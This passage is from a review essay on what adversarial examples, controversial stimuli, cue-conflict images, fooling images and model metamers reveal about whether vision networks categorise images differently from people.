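Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments with more tempting wrong answers. For a picture of a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", they offered the alternatives "missile", "table lamp" and "lighter", which can all have an orange glow. Across ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, just above the 25% expected from guessing. With randomly chosen alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People seem to have used obvious features such as colour to rule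 out unlikely labels, while the network was over 99% confident in a single label.

The perturbations in these pictures were visible, so an inability to see them can't easily explain why people disagreed with the network. For the same reason, we can learn little about signals people can't see from the cases where people and the network agreed. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the perturbed panda. They suggested that the limits of the eye and early vision might explain this, rather than the concepts people use to classify objects. They did not test this perceptual explanation.

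They also distinguished between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An ordinary classifier can't express this difference because it must choose a label from its list. So people who correctly guess the network's label have seen a resemblance, but they may not think the label describes the picture.

### Perturbations made with robust models

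The type of network used to make a perturbation matters a great deal. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations made with an ordinary network and with robust models of the same design. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had a length of up to 30 on the measure that Ilyas and colleagues used. Two photographs from the same collection typically differ by about 130.

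Perturbations of length 30 from the ordinary network had little effect on people, but with perturbations of that length from the best robust model, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Mixing in a real photograph of the target animal, with the change limited to the same length, had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect didn't depend on an unusually short glimpse.

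These perturbations were small by one measure, but not necessarily invisible. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, changes each colour value by about 20 of the 255 steps. Random noise of that length doesn't stop people recognising objects, but a perturbation of the same length made using a robust model can look like a dog's face. "Dog" may then be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, writing that anyone who tries to fool people without a time limit will need a better standard of correctness than human labels.

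The contrast between the two kinds of network is good evidence that ordinary networks respond to something people don't. The same people saw perturbations of equal length and reacted strongly only to those from robust networks, so they weren't insensitive to all changes of that size. But ordinary networks may also use ears and fur. An attacker looks for the easiest way to change a network's answer, and that may be to reverse some fragile pattern instead. The experiment doesn't show whether that pattern is a real signal or an error peculiar to the network, the question discussed in the previous section.

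Robust models don't fully match people either. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a robust network. A model that agrees with people about small changes may still categorise other pictures differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

### What the brain registers

Neurons can respond to changes that people barely notice. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing that helps them recognise objects. Nobody can directly calculate the best attack on a brain, so the researchers fitted a robust network to predict each site's responses. They used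 the network to design perturbations, showed the perturbed images to a monkey, and refitted the network to the results. They repeated this process over six days.

The neurons responded even to perturbations of length 1, which is a smaller change than turning a single black pixel white. Guo and colleagues describe a change of this size as barely noticeable to people. The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. Their true sensitivity could be higher, since the attacks relied on an imperfect model of the brain. Perturbations with an average length of 4 could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred.

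Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, went further and tried to control chosen neural sites in three macaques without affecting nearby ones. They typically shifted the targeted activity by 2.7 standard deviations, and a site's normal range spans about 4. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for unaltered pictures, and 514 times on average for perturbed ones. The perturbations looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers, but they didn't test this on people or ask the monkeys to classify anything. They suggested that many different brain states may correspond to the same visual experience.

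If that is right, the signal from a perturbation may travel most of the way through the brain without affecting what a person sees or says, so failing to notice a perturbation doesn't mean that the visual system has filtered it out.

But both teams designed their perturbations with robust networks, so the monkeys' neurons may not respond to the fragile patterns that fool ordinary networks. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, give some reason to think they don't. They used several networks to predict human brain scans, then looked for tiny perturbations that changed the predictions. Perturbations designed with one ordinary network often had little effect on the predictions of others, while those from robust networks carried over better and produced more meaningful changes. But they tested the perturbations only on the networks' predictions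 and didn't scan anyone's brain while the person looked at the perturbed pictures.

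## Do models and people sort clearly visible images the same way?

Most small perturbations are hard to see, so a difference in perception could explain why people and a network classify a perturbed image differently. That explanation is much less plausible for a picture of a clearly visible object. If people can look at the picture for as long as they like and nearly all call the object a lion, while a network calls it a frog, we can't easily explain the disagreement by saying that people missed something. The agreement among people matters because without it they might only be guessing at an unclear image.

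This argument has a gap, because a picture of a clearly visible animal can also contain a pattern that nobody sees. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, gave the example of a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners tend to photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. Such a network might agree with people on ordinary photographs but classify a clearly visible wolf as a pet because someone photographed it with a phone. The best test therefore uses robust models, which should respond less to invisible patterns.

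### Pictures designed to divide two models

Golan and colleagues search for pictures that two models confidently put in different classes, such as a digit that one model classifies as a 7 and the other as a 3. They call these pictures controversial stimuli. A person's judgment can't match both models, so each picture is evidence against at least one of them as an account of human vision. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, a controversial stimulus doesn't need a correct label.

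In their first experiment, 30 people judged 720 controversial pictures made with nine models of digit recognition. The model that best predicted people's answers was generative, meaning it had learned what pictures of each digit look like, not just how to tell the digits apart. When the search looked for pictures that this kind of model and an ordinary classifier would label differently, the result almost always looked to people like the generative model's answer. But when it compared two ordinary classifiers, people usually couldn't recognise a digit in the result. Such pictures reveal a failure in the classifiers, but they can't show whether people and models put the boundary between a 3 and a 7 in the same place.

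*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a study by Itay Reznik, Moshe Sipper, Raz Lapid and Tal Golan from November 2026, used pictures that people could make more sense of. The researchers took four robust models trained on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. They then used an image generator, which turns a list of 128 numbers and a blend of two classes into a picture. For each pair of models, a search program tried 22 settings of the generator at a time, for up to 500 rounds, and moved towards settings that made the models disagree. The researchers scored each finished picture x by

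$$C(x)=\min\{\,p_1(A\mid x),\;p_2(B\mid x)\,\}$$

Here p₁(A | x) is the probability the first model assigns to class A, and p₂(B | x) is the probability the second assigns to class B. The score is high only when both models assign high probabilities to their conflicting answers.

Four of the classes were animals (lion, golden retriever, indigo bird and tailed frog), and four were vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). Four models make six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign a different class to each model in a pair. Keeping the three highest-scoring pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, with no time limit, so ten people saw each picture. They chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

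### Four models at chance

Each model matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures where it and another model gave different answers. The majority answer of the other nine judges was a much better predictor of a person's choice, matching it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under strong attack | Match with people on pictures aimed at it |
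|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

The last column is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The two models behind each picture give opposite answers, and people had to choose one of those answers, so agreeing with one model meant disagreeing with the other. The four scores therefore have to average 50%, whatever people chose. The average must also be 50% for the pictures on which all ten people agreed, where the models' scores ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%, and for the answers that people called certain, where the models' scores ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%.

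The design allowed that total to be split unevenly among the four models. Reznik and colleagues simulated experiments in which people's preferences matched those of one of the models, with a realistic amount of inconsistency. That model scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, leaving the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real experiment, people agreed with a given model in each pair between 42.1% and 57.9% of the time. None of these splits differed reliably from an even one, so none of the four models comes close to sorting these pictures as people do.

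ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L matched people weakly on a finer measure that also accounted for how confident people and models were. They scored 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Seventeen models that played no part in the search

The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models, which the researchers had not used to make or select the pictures and whose agreement with people the design did not hold to 50%. On average, these models matched an individual person 67.3% of the time (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The average model's agreement with a person exceeded the 50% expected from guessing by a little over half as much as another person's did.

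The models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. If training had given them all the same non-human categories, they should have agreed with one another much more often. Each model seems to sort images differently from people largely in its own way, which fits model-specific errors at least as well as it fits shared non-human categories.

The gap of 14 percentage points doesn't measure how often robust models and people disagree about everyday pictures. The pictures came from a search for ones that divide robust models, and the 17 models resemble the four used in that search. All of them learned to classify ImageNet photographs and to resist the same kind of attack, and some share a basic design, so they are likely to misclassify some of the same pictures. Nobody searched for pictures that divide people. Reznik and colleagues accept that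 individual people may have similar weak spots, but finding them would be difficult. A single run of the search could try 11,000 pictures on a model, far more than anyone could show to one person.

The pictures also have no true label. The generator blended two classes, so a picture may lie somewhere between a lion and a garbage truck, and there is no real object to check the label against. People's shared judgment is a reasonable standard for what people mean by "lion", but we can't determine from the study whether a model that disagrees has a different category or is misapplying the human one.

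### Could hidden patterns still explain the gap?

An attacker who changes each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255 can still overturn about 41% of ResNet-101's correct answers and 22% of Swin-L's. These models still respond to patterns that people can hardly see, and such patterns may have determined some of their answers in the study. Adversarial training directly stabilises a model's answers only for images very close to its training photographs. Reznik and colleagues' pictures didn't have to be that close to any training photograph, so the models may be even more fragile on them.

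Hidden patterns probably don't explain the whole gap, though. The search could vary only 130 numbers, not individual pixels. The generator turned these numbers into pictures 128 pixels wide, which the researchers then enlarged for the models. The search therefore had little scope to add a fine pattern that would fool a particular model, although generators can leave faint traces of their own.

If hidden patterns were the main cause, we would also expect the more robust of the 17 models to agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues tested whether agreement with people correlated with a model's size, its accuracy on ordinary photographs or its accuracy under attack. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically reliable. But with so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

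A more direct test would be to alter each picture too slightly for people to notice, for example with a faint blur, and see whether the models' answers change. Reznik and colleagues did not report such a test.

Even if a hidden pattern changed the model's answer for some pictures, the object was still visible, and the model gave it less weight than people did. The question is then how people and models weigh different kinds of evidence, which researchers have studied for years using pictures whose competing clues are meant to be visible.

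### A cat's outline and an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software that repaints one picture with the surface texture of another, producing, for example, the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted 1,280 such pictures into 16 everyday categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

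Relying on texture works well for the photographs in ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, much too small to show an animal's outline, still had the correct label among its five top-ranked labels for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the objects. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. In 2023 researchers at Google reported 87% for a classifier with 22 billion parameters. The reliance on texture therefore depends heavily on training and isn't built into neural networks.

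In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) identified faults in the test. The software spread the second picture's surface over the background as well as the object, and it also carried over parts of that picture's outlines. People had answered by clicking on icons that showed the shapes of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

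The clues were not always easy to recognise either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify the shape in some of the pictures and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with one another was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Someone who can't recognise the elephant skin may answer "cat" without preferring shape.

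Kim and colleagues also objected to the usual score, which counts shape answers as a fraction of all answers that match either clue. A model that recognises the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%. They made new pictures meant to isolate one clue at a time. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the old pictures to 0.49 on the new ones. Adversarial training had seemed to push networks strongly towards shape, but it made no reliable difference with the new pictures. However, showing the clues separately measures how well a model can use each one, and this may not predict which clue it follows when they conflict.

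Burgert and colleagues also avoided conflicts between clues, and instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them, smoothed away texture, or removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the results into 16 categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that they kept:

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
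|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic network's performance dropped most when shuffling broke up small parts of objects, such as a face or a wheel. Better training removed much of this weakness. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with written captions, came very close to people on every test. Burgert and colleagues caution that modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble some of these tests, so training may have prepared the newer networks for them.

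The same researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on other kinds of image and found that the networks relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. Networks seem to use whichever visible clues are informative in their training data. On clear photographs of common objects, a network can come to use these clues much as people do. But it may still disagree with people about stranger pictures, such as those that Reznik and colleagues generated.

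### Can a prompt change which clue a model follows?

Vision-language models accept text along with pictures, so researchers can tell them which clue to use. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested this on Geirhos and colleagues' pictures. When asked which option best described a picture, the models went by shape between 53% and 74% of the time. Telling them to identify the shape or the texture changed some answers, and models were usually easier to push towards texture than towards shape. The researchers also had a second language model search for more effective wording. Depending on the prompt, one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, went by shape between 49% and 72% of the time, still far below the human figure of 96%. The prompts had little effect on how often it recognised one of the two clues.

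Instructions also have limited effect on whether people sort by shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues note that participants in a study by Geirhos and colleagues still went by shape about 70% of the time when told to ignore it and go by texture.

Language may have more influence during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with language guidance classified images by shape markedly more often than standard networks did when the two clues conflicted.

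A model with a stronger preference for shape may still struggle to recognise objects from shape alone. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 vision-language models on objects in full colour and as plain silhouettes. Their hardest set contained 1,160 Pokémon, cartoon creatures that often differ only in details such as horns or tails. GPT-4.1 named 79.0% of them in colour and 49.5% in silhouette. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.2% to 23.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 65.1% to 53.1%.

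The comparison with people is weak. Baranwal and colleagues say that dedicated fans recognise about 70% of the silhouettes from the first generation of Pokémon, but they did not test people on the full set. They also shrank every silhouette to at most 200 pixels across, which may have removed details that the models needed. The models they named date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Failing to name a silhouette also doesn't show that a model categorises differently from people, because the models had lost evidence, much as people do when a picture is too dark.

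### Does a different weighting make a different concept?

A model that gives more weight to elephant skin than to a cat's outline may still be trying to work out which animal is in the picture. If so, the right weight for each clue depends on how reliable it is. The rule is simplest for measurements. Suppose that two independent instruments give readings q₁ and q₂ of the same length, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂ and no tendency to read too high or too low. The most accurate weighted average is

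$$\hat q = w\,q_1+(1-w)\,q_2,\qquad w=\frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

If the first instrument is typically off by 1 millimetre and the second by 2, the first should get a weight of 0.8. Someone with a worse version of the first instrument should give it less weight, but both people are still measuring the same length.

A judge can also give clues the wrong weights. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were given two slightly conflicting clues to the same quantity, one in an image and one in words. The models' average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. A model that almost ignores the image will estimate the quantity badly, but that doesn't mean it has a different idea of what the quantity is.

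ResNet-50 may have used texture as the neighbour used dog hairs to find the woman's gloves, because it was a good clue in the training photographs. In the repainted pictures, that clue was misleading. But a network would give the same answers if its concept of an elephant were simply something with elephant skin. We can't tell from the weights alone which explanation is right. When participants in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment were told to ignore shape, their texture answers rose from about 4% to 30%, but their concept of a cat presumably stayed the same.

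How a model handles conflicting clues might tell us more than which clue it follows. Someone who sees a cat's outline covered in elephant skin should be less sure than someone who sees an ordinary cat. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the three vision-language models they examined put almost all their confidence in a single answer. For one model, the second choice was not the category suggested by the other clue in 70.7% of cases, so it usually wasn't treating the picture as a close call between a cat and an elephant.

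This looks like a failure to weigh evidence sensibly, and a model can fail in that way while having the ordinary concept of a cat. But the model may instead have a different category, in which one clue settles membership. It would then have no reason to hesitate over the other clue, just as a person who counts any closed figure with three straight sides as a triangle has no reason to hesitate over its colour. The effect of prompts counts somewhat against this second reading, because a hint shouldn't change a fixed definition, although a model told to identify the texture is arguably answering a different question. The models' confidence may also come partly from having to reply with a single letter.

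New words offer a cleaner comparison, because nobody has learned beforehand what they cover. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) invented names for 90 familiar and made-up objects and altered each object in up to 20 steps. Thirty people and five vision-language models saw an original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. People and models largely agreed about which kinds of change mattered most. Adding or removing parts lowered the ratings more than changing the texture did. But after ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models' averages were still between 4 and 6.

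The models may have had wider categories, or they may just have been more inclined to agree. To check, Tür and colleagues showed one model, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects. It gave a rating of 6, meaning "agree", in 30% of cases. So, at least for that model, a high rating is poor evidence of where a category ends.

Another of their results points more clearly to a difference in categories. By the last step, people rated the made-up objects two points lower than the familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly depended on whether the object was familiar. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of an established kind, such as a frog, as having an underlying nature that survives changes in appearance, and that models rely mostly on visual similarity. If that is right, people and models could see the same changes and still disagree about whether the name applied. But the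 models' ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, which would have partly hidden any similar effect in the models. The researchers also checked 100 of the more complex alterations to the pictures and found 18 faulty.

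## What do models accept as members of a category that people would reject?

A concept depends on what it excludes as well as what it includes. Most of the pictures in the previous section showed something that people could recognise. Researchers have also searched for any picture, recognisable or not, that a network will confidently call a starfish or a cat.

### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes an early search of this kind, which used an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, the algorithm kept the picture to which the network had given the highest probability so far. At each step it altered one of these pictures at random, and the new picture replaced the current one for any class in which the network gave it a higher probability. One form of the algorithm altered individual pixels. Another altered a formula that turned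 each pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

An evolutionary algorithm needed fewer than 50 generations to produce pictures that looked nothing like handwritten digits but that a digit-recognition network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Fooling a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet was harder. Altering individual pixels produced pictures that looked like television static, and these reached at least 99% confidence for only 45 classes. Patterned pictures reached a median confidence of 88.1% across all the classes, similar to that for ordinary photographs.

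Many of the patterned pictures contained some features of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The program needed to produce only the features that distinguished a starfish from the other 999 classes. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some copies of a repeated element, the network often became slightly less confident, so it had been treating the extra copies as extra evidence.

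People can see the orange and the stitching, so we don't need a hidden signal to explain why the network accepted these pictures. The static may contain patterns that people can't see, so that case is less clear. The network may also have accepted some of the static because of errors specific to that network. When the researchers bred patterned pictures for one network and showed them to a network of a different design, the second gave the same label only about a fifth of the time.

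### Changes that a network ignores

Extra sensitivity can explain why an observer separates two things that look the same to everyone else, but not why it treats two things as the same when everyone else can easily tell them apart. A good nose helps a dog distinguish two gloves that look identical, but it doesn't stop the dog from seeing that one glove is twice as big as the other. If the dog ignores the size, either its eyesight is poor or it sees the size and doesn't use it.

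Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network in which they could rule out poor eyesight. Every step of its calculation can run backwards, so the numbers at the end contain everything needed to rebuild the picture exactly. In the ImageNet version, 1,000 of these numbers, z_s, determine the probabilities of the classes. The rest, z_n, have no effect on the answer. The researchers took z_s from one picture, x₁, and z_n from another, x₂, and ran the network F backwards:

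$$x_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big)$$

The new picture looked like x₂, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as x₁. The network classified ordinary photographs about as well as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. An approximate form of the attack also worked on an ordinary network that can't be run backwards.

The information that distinguished the two pictures was still present at the last step, but the network didn't use it. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the unused numbers, and it did better than the original. So if we count everything before the last step as the sensor, the fault is in the rule.

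Some of the things a model wrongly accepts into a category can simply be errors. In one artificial task, a network had to say whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on the inner or outer of two nested spheres. It learned to do this with 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. Geometry settles which sphere a point is on, so these mistakes don't suggest that the network has a different concept of "inner".

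Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using further clues once it can predict the labels. To test this, they added a single pixel to each picture of a digit, and the pixel's position indicated which digit it was. An ordinary network made no errors on the training pictures, but it got 73.8% of the test pictures wrong when the pixel was removed, although the digits were as clear as before. The researchers also tried a loss that penalises a network for leaving information about the class in the unused numbers. This cut the reversible network's error rate without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

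### When resistance to attack goes too far

Adversarial training can make a network ignore changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explained this using the smallest change Δ that would lead people to put a picture x in a different class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\,\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\,\}$$

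Here O is the label people give, y is the original label, and ⊥ means that people don't recognise any of the classes. If a network keeps its answer for every change up to a size larger than ε*, it must get this altered picture wrong. If it resists only smaller changes, it may still be fooled by larger ones that make no difference to people. A better measure of the size of a change would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying every picture correctly.

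They tested this on handwritten digits. For each digit, a program found the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to match it. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded 37% of the time and the researcher 88%.

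Networks trained to resist attacks did worse than ordinary networks on the successfully altered pictures. With changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these pictures, while one adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. These results come from at most a few dozen pictures. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported the same pattern.

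A mathematical proof guaranteed that another network would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested the network on all 100 of the program's alterations. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the original label would still be right after any such change.

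Such a network can score well on ordinary tests because people centred and cleaned up the digits in this collection, which makes the number of bright pixels a fairly good sign of an 8. This clue is hard for an attacker to reverse, so it is the opposite of a non-robust feature. But it can mislead a network just as badly, because an image can have many bright pixels without being an 8.

People could see these changes, and the network received every pixel, so its extra sensitivity can't explain the disagreement. But its training had in effect taught it to ignore such changes. Adversarial training can therefore create a difference in category, which makes it harder to use robust models to test for one. The same problem could arise with photographs, since Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length 19, while random noise of that length was imperceptible.

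### Pictures that a network treats as equivalent

Metamers are lights that look exactly the same colour despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks. They recorded a network's internal activity at one stage as it processed a photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. All later stages then matched too, so the network gave both pictures the same label.

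About 20 people in each experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from a network's early stages looked much like the original photograph. Those from the last stages often looked like noise, and people identified them about as often as they would by guessing. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the first experiments. It also happened with networks trained without labels, and with networks trained on repainted pictures to rely less on texture.

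Unlike the reversible network, these networks may have lost the information that distinguished the noise from the photograph. If we count the stages up to the match as the sensor, this is a perceptual difference, but the network has less evidence than people do, whereas the dog has more.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, and training with random noise did not. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). A network can correctly label everything that looks like a photograph of a dog and also give that label to many images that do not look like one.

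Other networks also struggled to recognise one network's late-stage metamers, and they did best on the ones that people recognised best. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network is insensitive to some differences that other networks detect, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites as consistent with its own results. Individual people might have similar idiosyncrasies, but nobody can compute metamers for a human brain to check. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have these idiosyncrasies, because changes in training and design reduced them in networks.

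How strange the pictures look also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes another way to find pictures that a network treats as equivalent. For the late stages of ordinary networks, it found pictures that were further from the original photographs than metamers were, but other networks recognised them far more often. These networks therefore treat more than just noise as equivalent to a photograph.

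### How large is a network's "cat"?

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure everything that a network accepts. For a class c, they studied the set of all possible pictures x to which the network gives a probability above 90%:

$$\{\,x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\,\}$$

D is the number of colour values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample this set, they filled a picture with random values and repeatedly changed them in the direction that most increased the probability of c, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stopped once the probability passed 90%, then repeated this with new random pictures, up to a million times.

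They then estimated how many dimensions the samples spread across. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variance λ of the samples along each of D independent directions:

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3. The results were far higher for the networks' sets than for photographs of the same classes:

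| Network | Colour values | Dimension of the network's set | Dimension of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure estimates the number of dimensions in the set (the independent ways to move within it) from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was at least 500, compared with about 20 for photographs. The true figure is probably much higher, because this method needs an enormous number of samples when there are many dimensions.

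Salvatore and colleagues argue that these large sets explain adversarial examples. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog will be close to it. They illustrated this with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of d dimensions at a random place in the space of pictures. Its average squared distance from a random picture is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2$$

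where R is a typical radius. The 6 appears because the difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. An ellipsoid with 20 dimensions would be at a squared distance of about 3,052/6, or 509, almost as far away as another random picture. For one with all 3,072 dimensions, the distance fell to about 50. That is still much more than an attacker needs, because changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The ellipsoid shows why more dimensions bring a set closer, but not why it is close enough for an ordinary attack.

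Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The sets had fewer dimensions in networks with higher robust accuracy. The squared distance from a random picture to a set was about 600 for those with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most. Nearly all the samples looked like noise. The exceptions came from the most robust networks, including one with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, which produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from sets of only 80 to 140 dimensions.

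These results are less independent than they seem. If the search only has to change a random picture slightly, the sample is still mostly random noise, which varies in every direction, so a short distance almost guarantees a high dimension. Robust networks are also typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold excludes many ordinary photographs for them but few for an ordinary network. This difference in confidence may explain some of the difference in dimension.

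For CLIP, the network trained on captions, the set for "a photo of a bedroom" was about as large as the set for a meaningless string of letters. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.6 for membership, but real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a short description, and white noise about 0.25. The "bedroom" set therefore leaves out most photographs of bedrooms. It shows that an attacker can push CLIP to an extreme score for any text, but it is a poor guide to what CLIP would ordinarily treat as a bedroom.

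### What would people accept?

Salvatore and colleagues used natural photographs to stand in for the pictures that people would accept, instead of testing people. But people accept far more than natural photographs. They would still accept a photograph of a cat as a cat if faint noise were added, whichever of the 3,072 values the noise changed. Strictly speaking, then, the set of pictures that people accept also has 3,072 dimensions.

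The participation ratio would hardly reflect this, because it gives little weight to directions in which the pictures vary only slightly. Suppose photographs of cats have a participation ratio of 10, and we add noise equal to a tenth of their total variance, spread evenly over all directions. The ratio rises only to about 12, but the strict number of dimensions, which the nearest-neighbour method tries to estimate, rises to 3,072.

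Comparing 3,060 dimensions with 10 exaggerates the difference if we treat it as a comparison of two categories. Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks accept exponentially many pictures that people would reject, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. But volume doesn't depend on dimension alone, and the set of pictures that people accept has a volume too. A fair comparison would use the same kind of search on networks and people, but nobody can run that search on a person.

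The samples themselves are better evidence. They look like static, but the network classifies them as cats or trucks with more than 90% confidence. Hidden patterns may well have raised that confidence, but showing people those patterns would hardly persuade them that a square of static is a photograph of a truck. So unless the network is making a mistake, it seems to categorise images differently from people, rather than just perceiving them differently, which is how Salvatore and colleagues describe the misalignment.

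### Large changes that leave the label alone

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) looked for large changes to a picture that leave the network's answer the same, whereas the usual attack uses small changes to alter it. The attack moves a picture at least a chosen distance from the original while adjusting it to keep the network confident in the correct label.

The attacked network still gave the original label to 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures altered by a distance of 16, which is equal to changing every colour value by about 74 of the 255 steps. A separately trained network labelled 48.5% of them correctly, compared with 93% of unaltered pictures. Five people recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures but only 8% of the most altered ones, and answered "cannot tell" for 83% of those. The 8% and 83% figures come from only 12 judgements.

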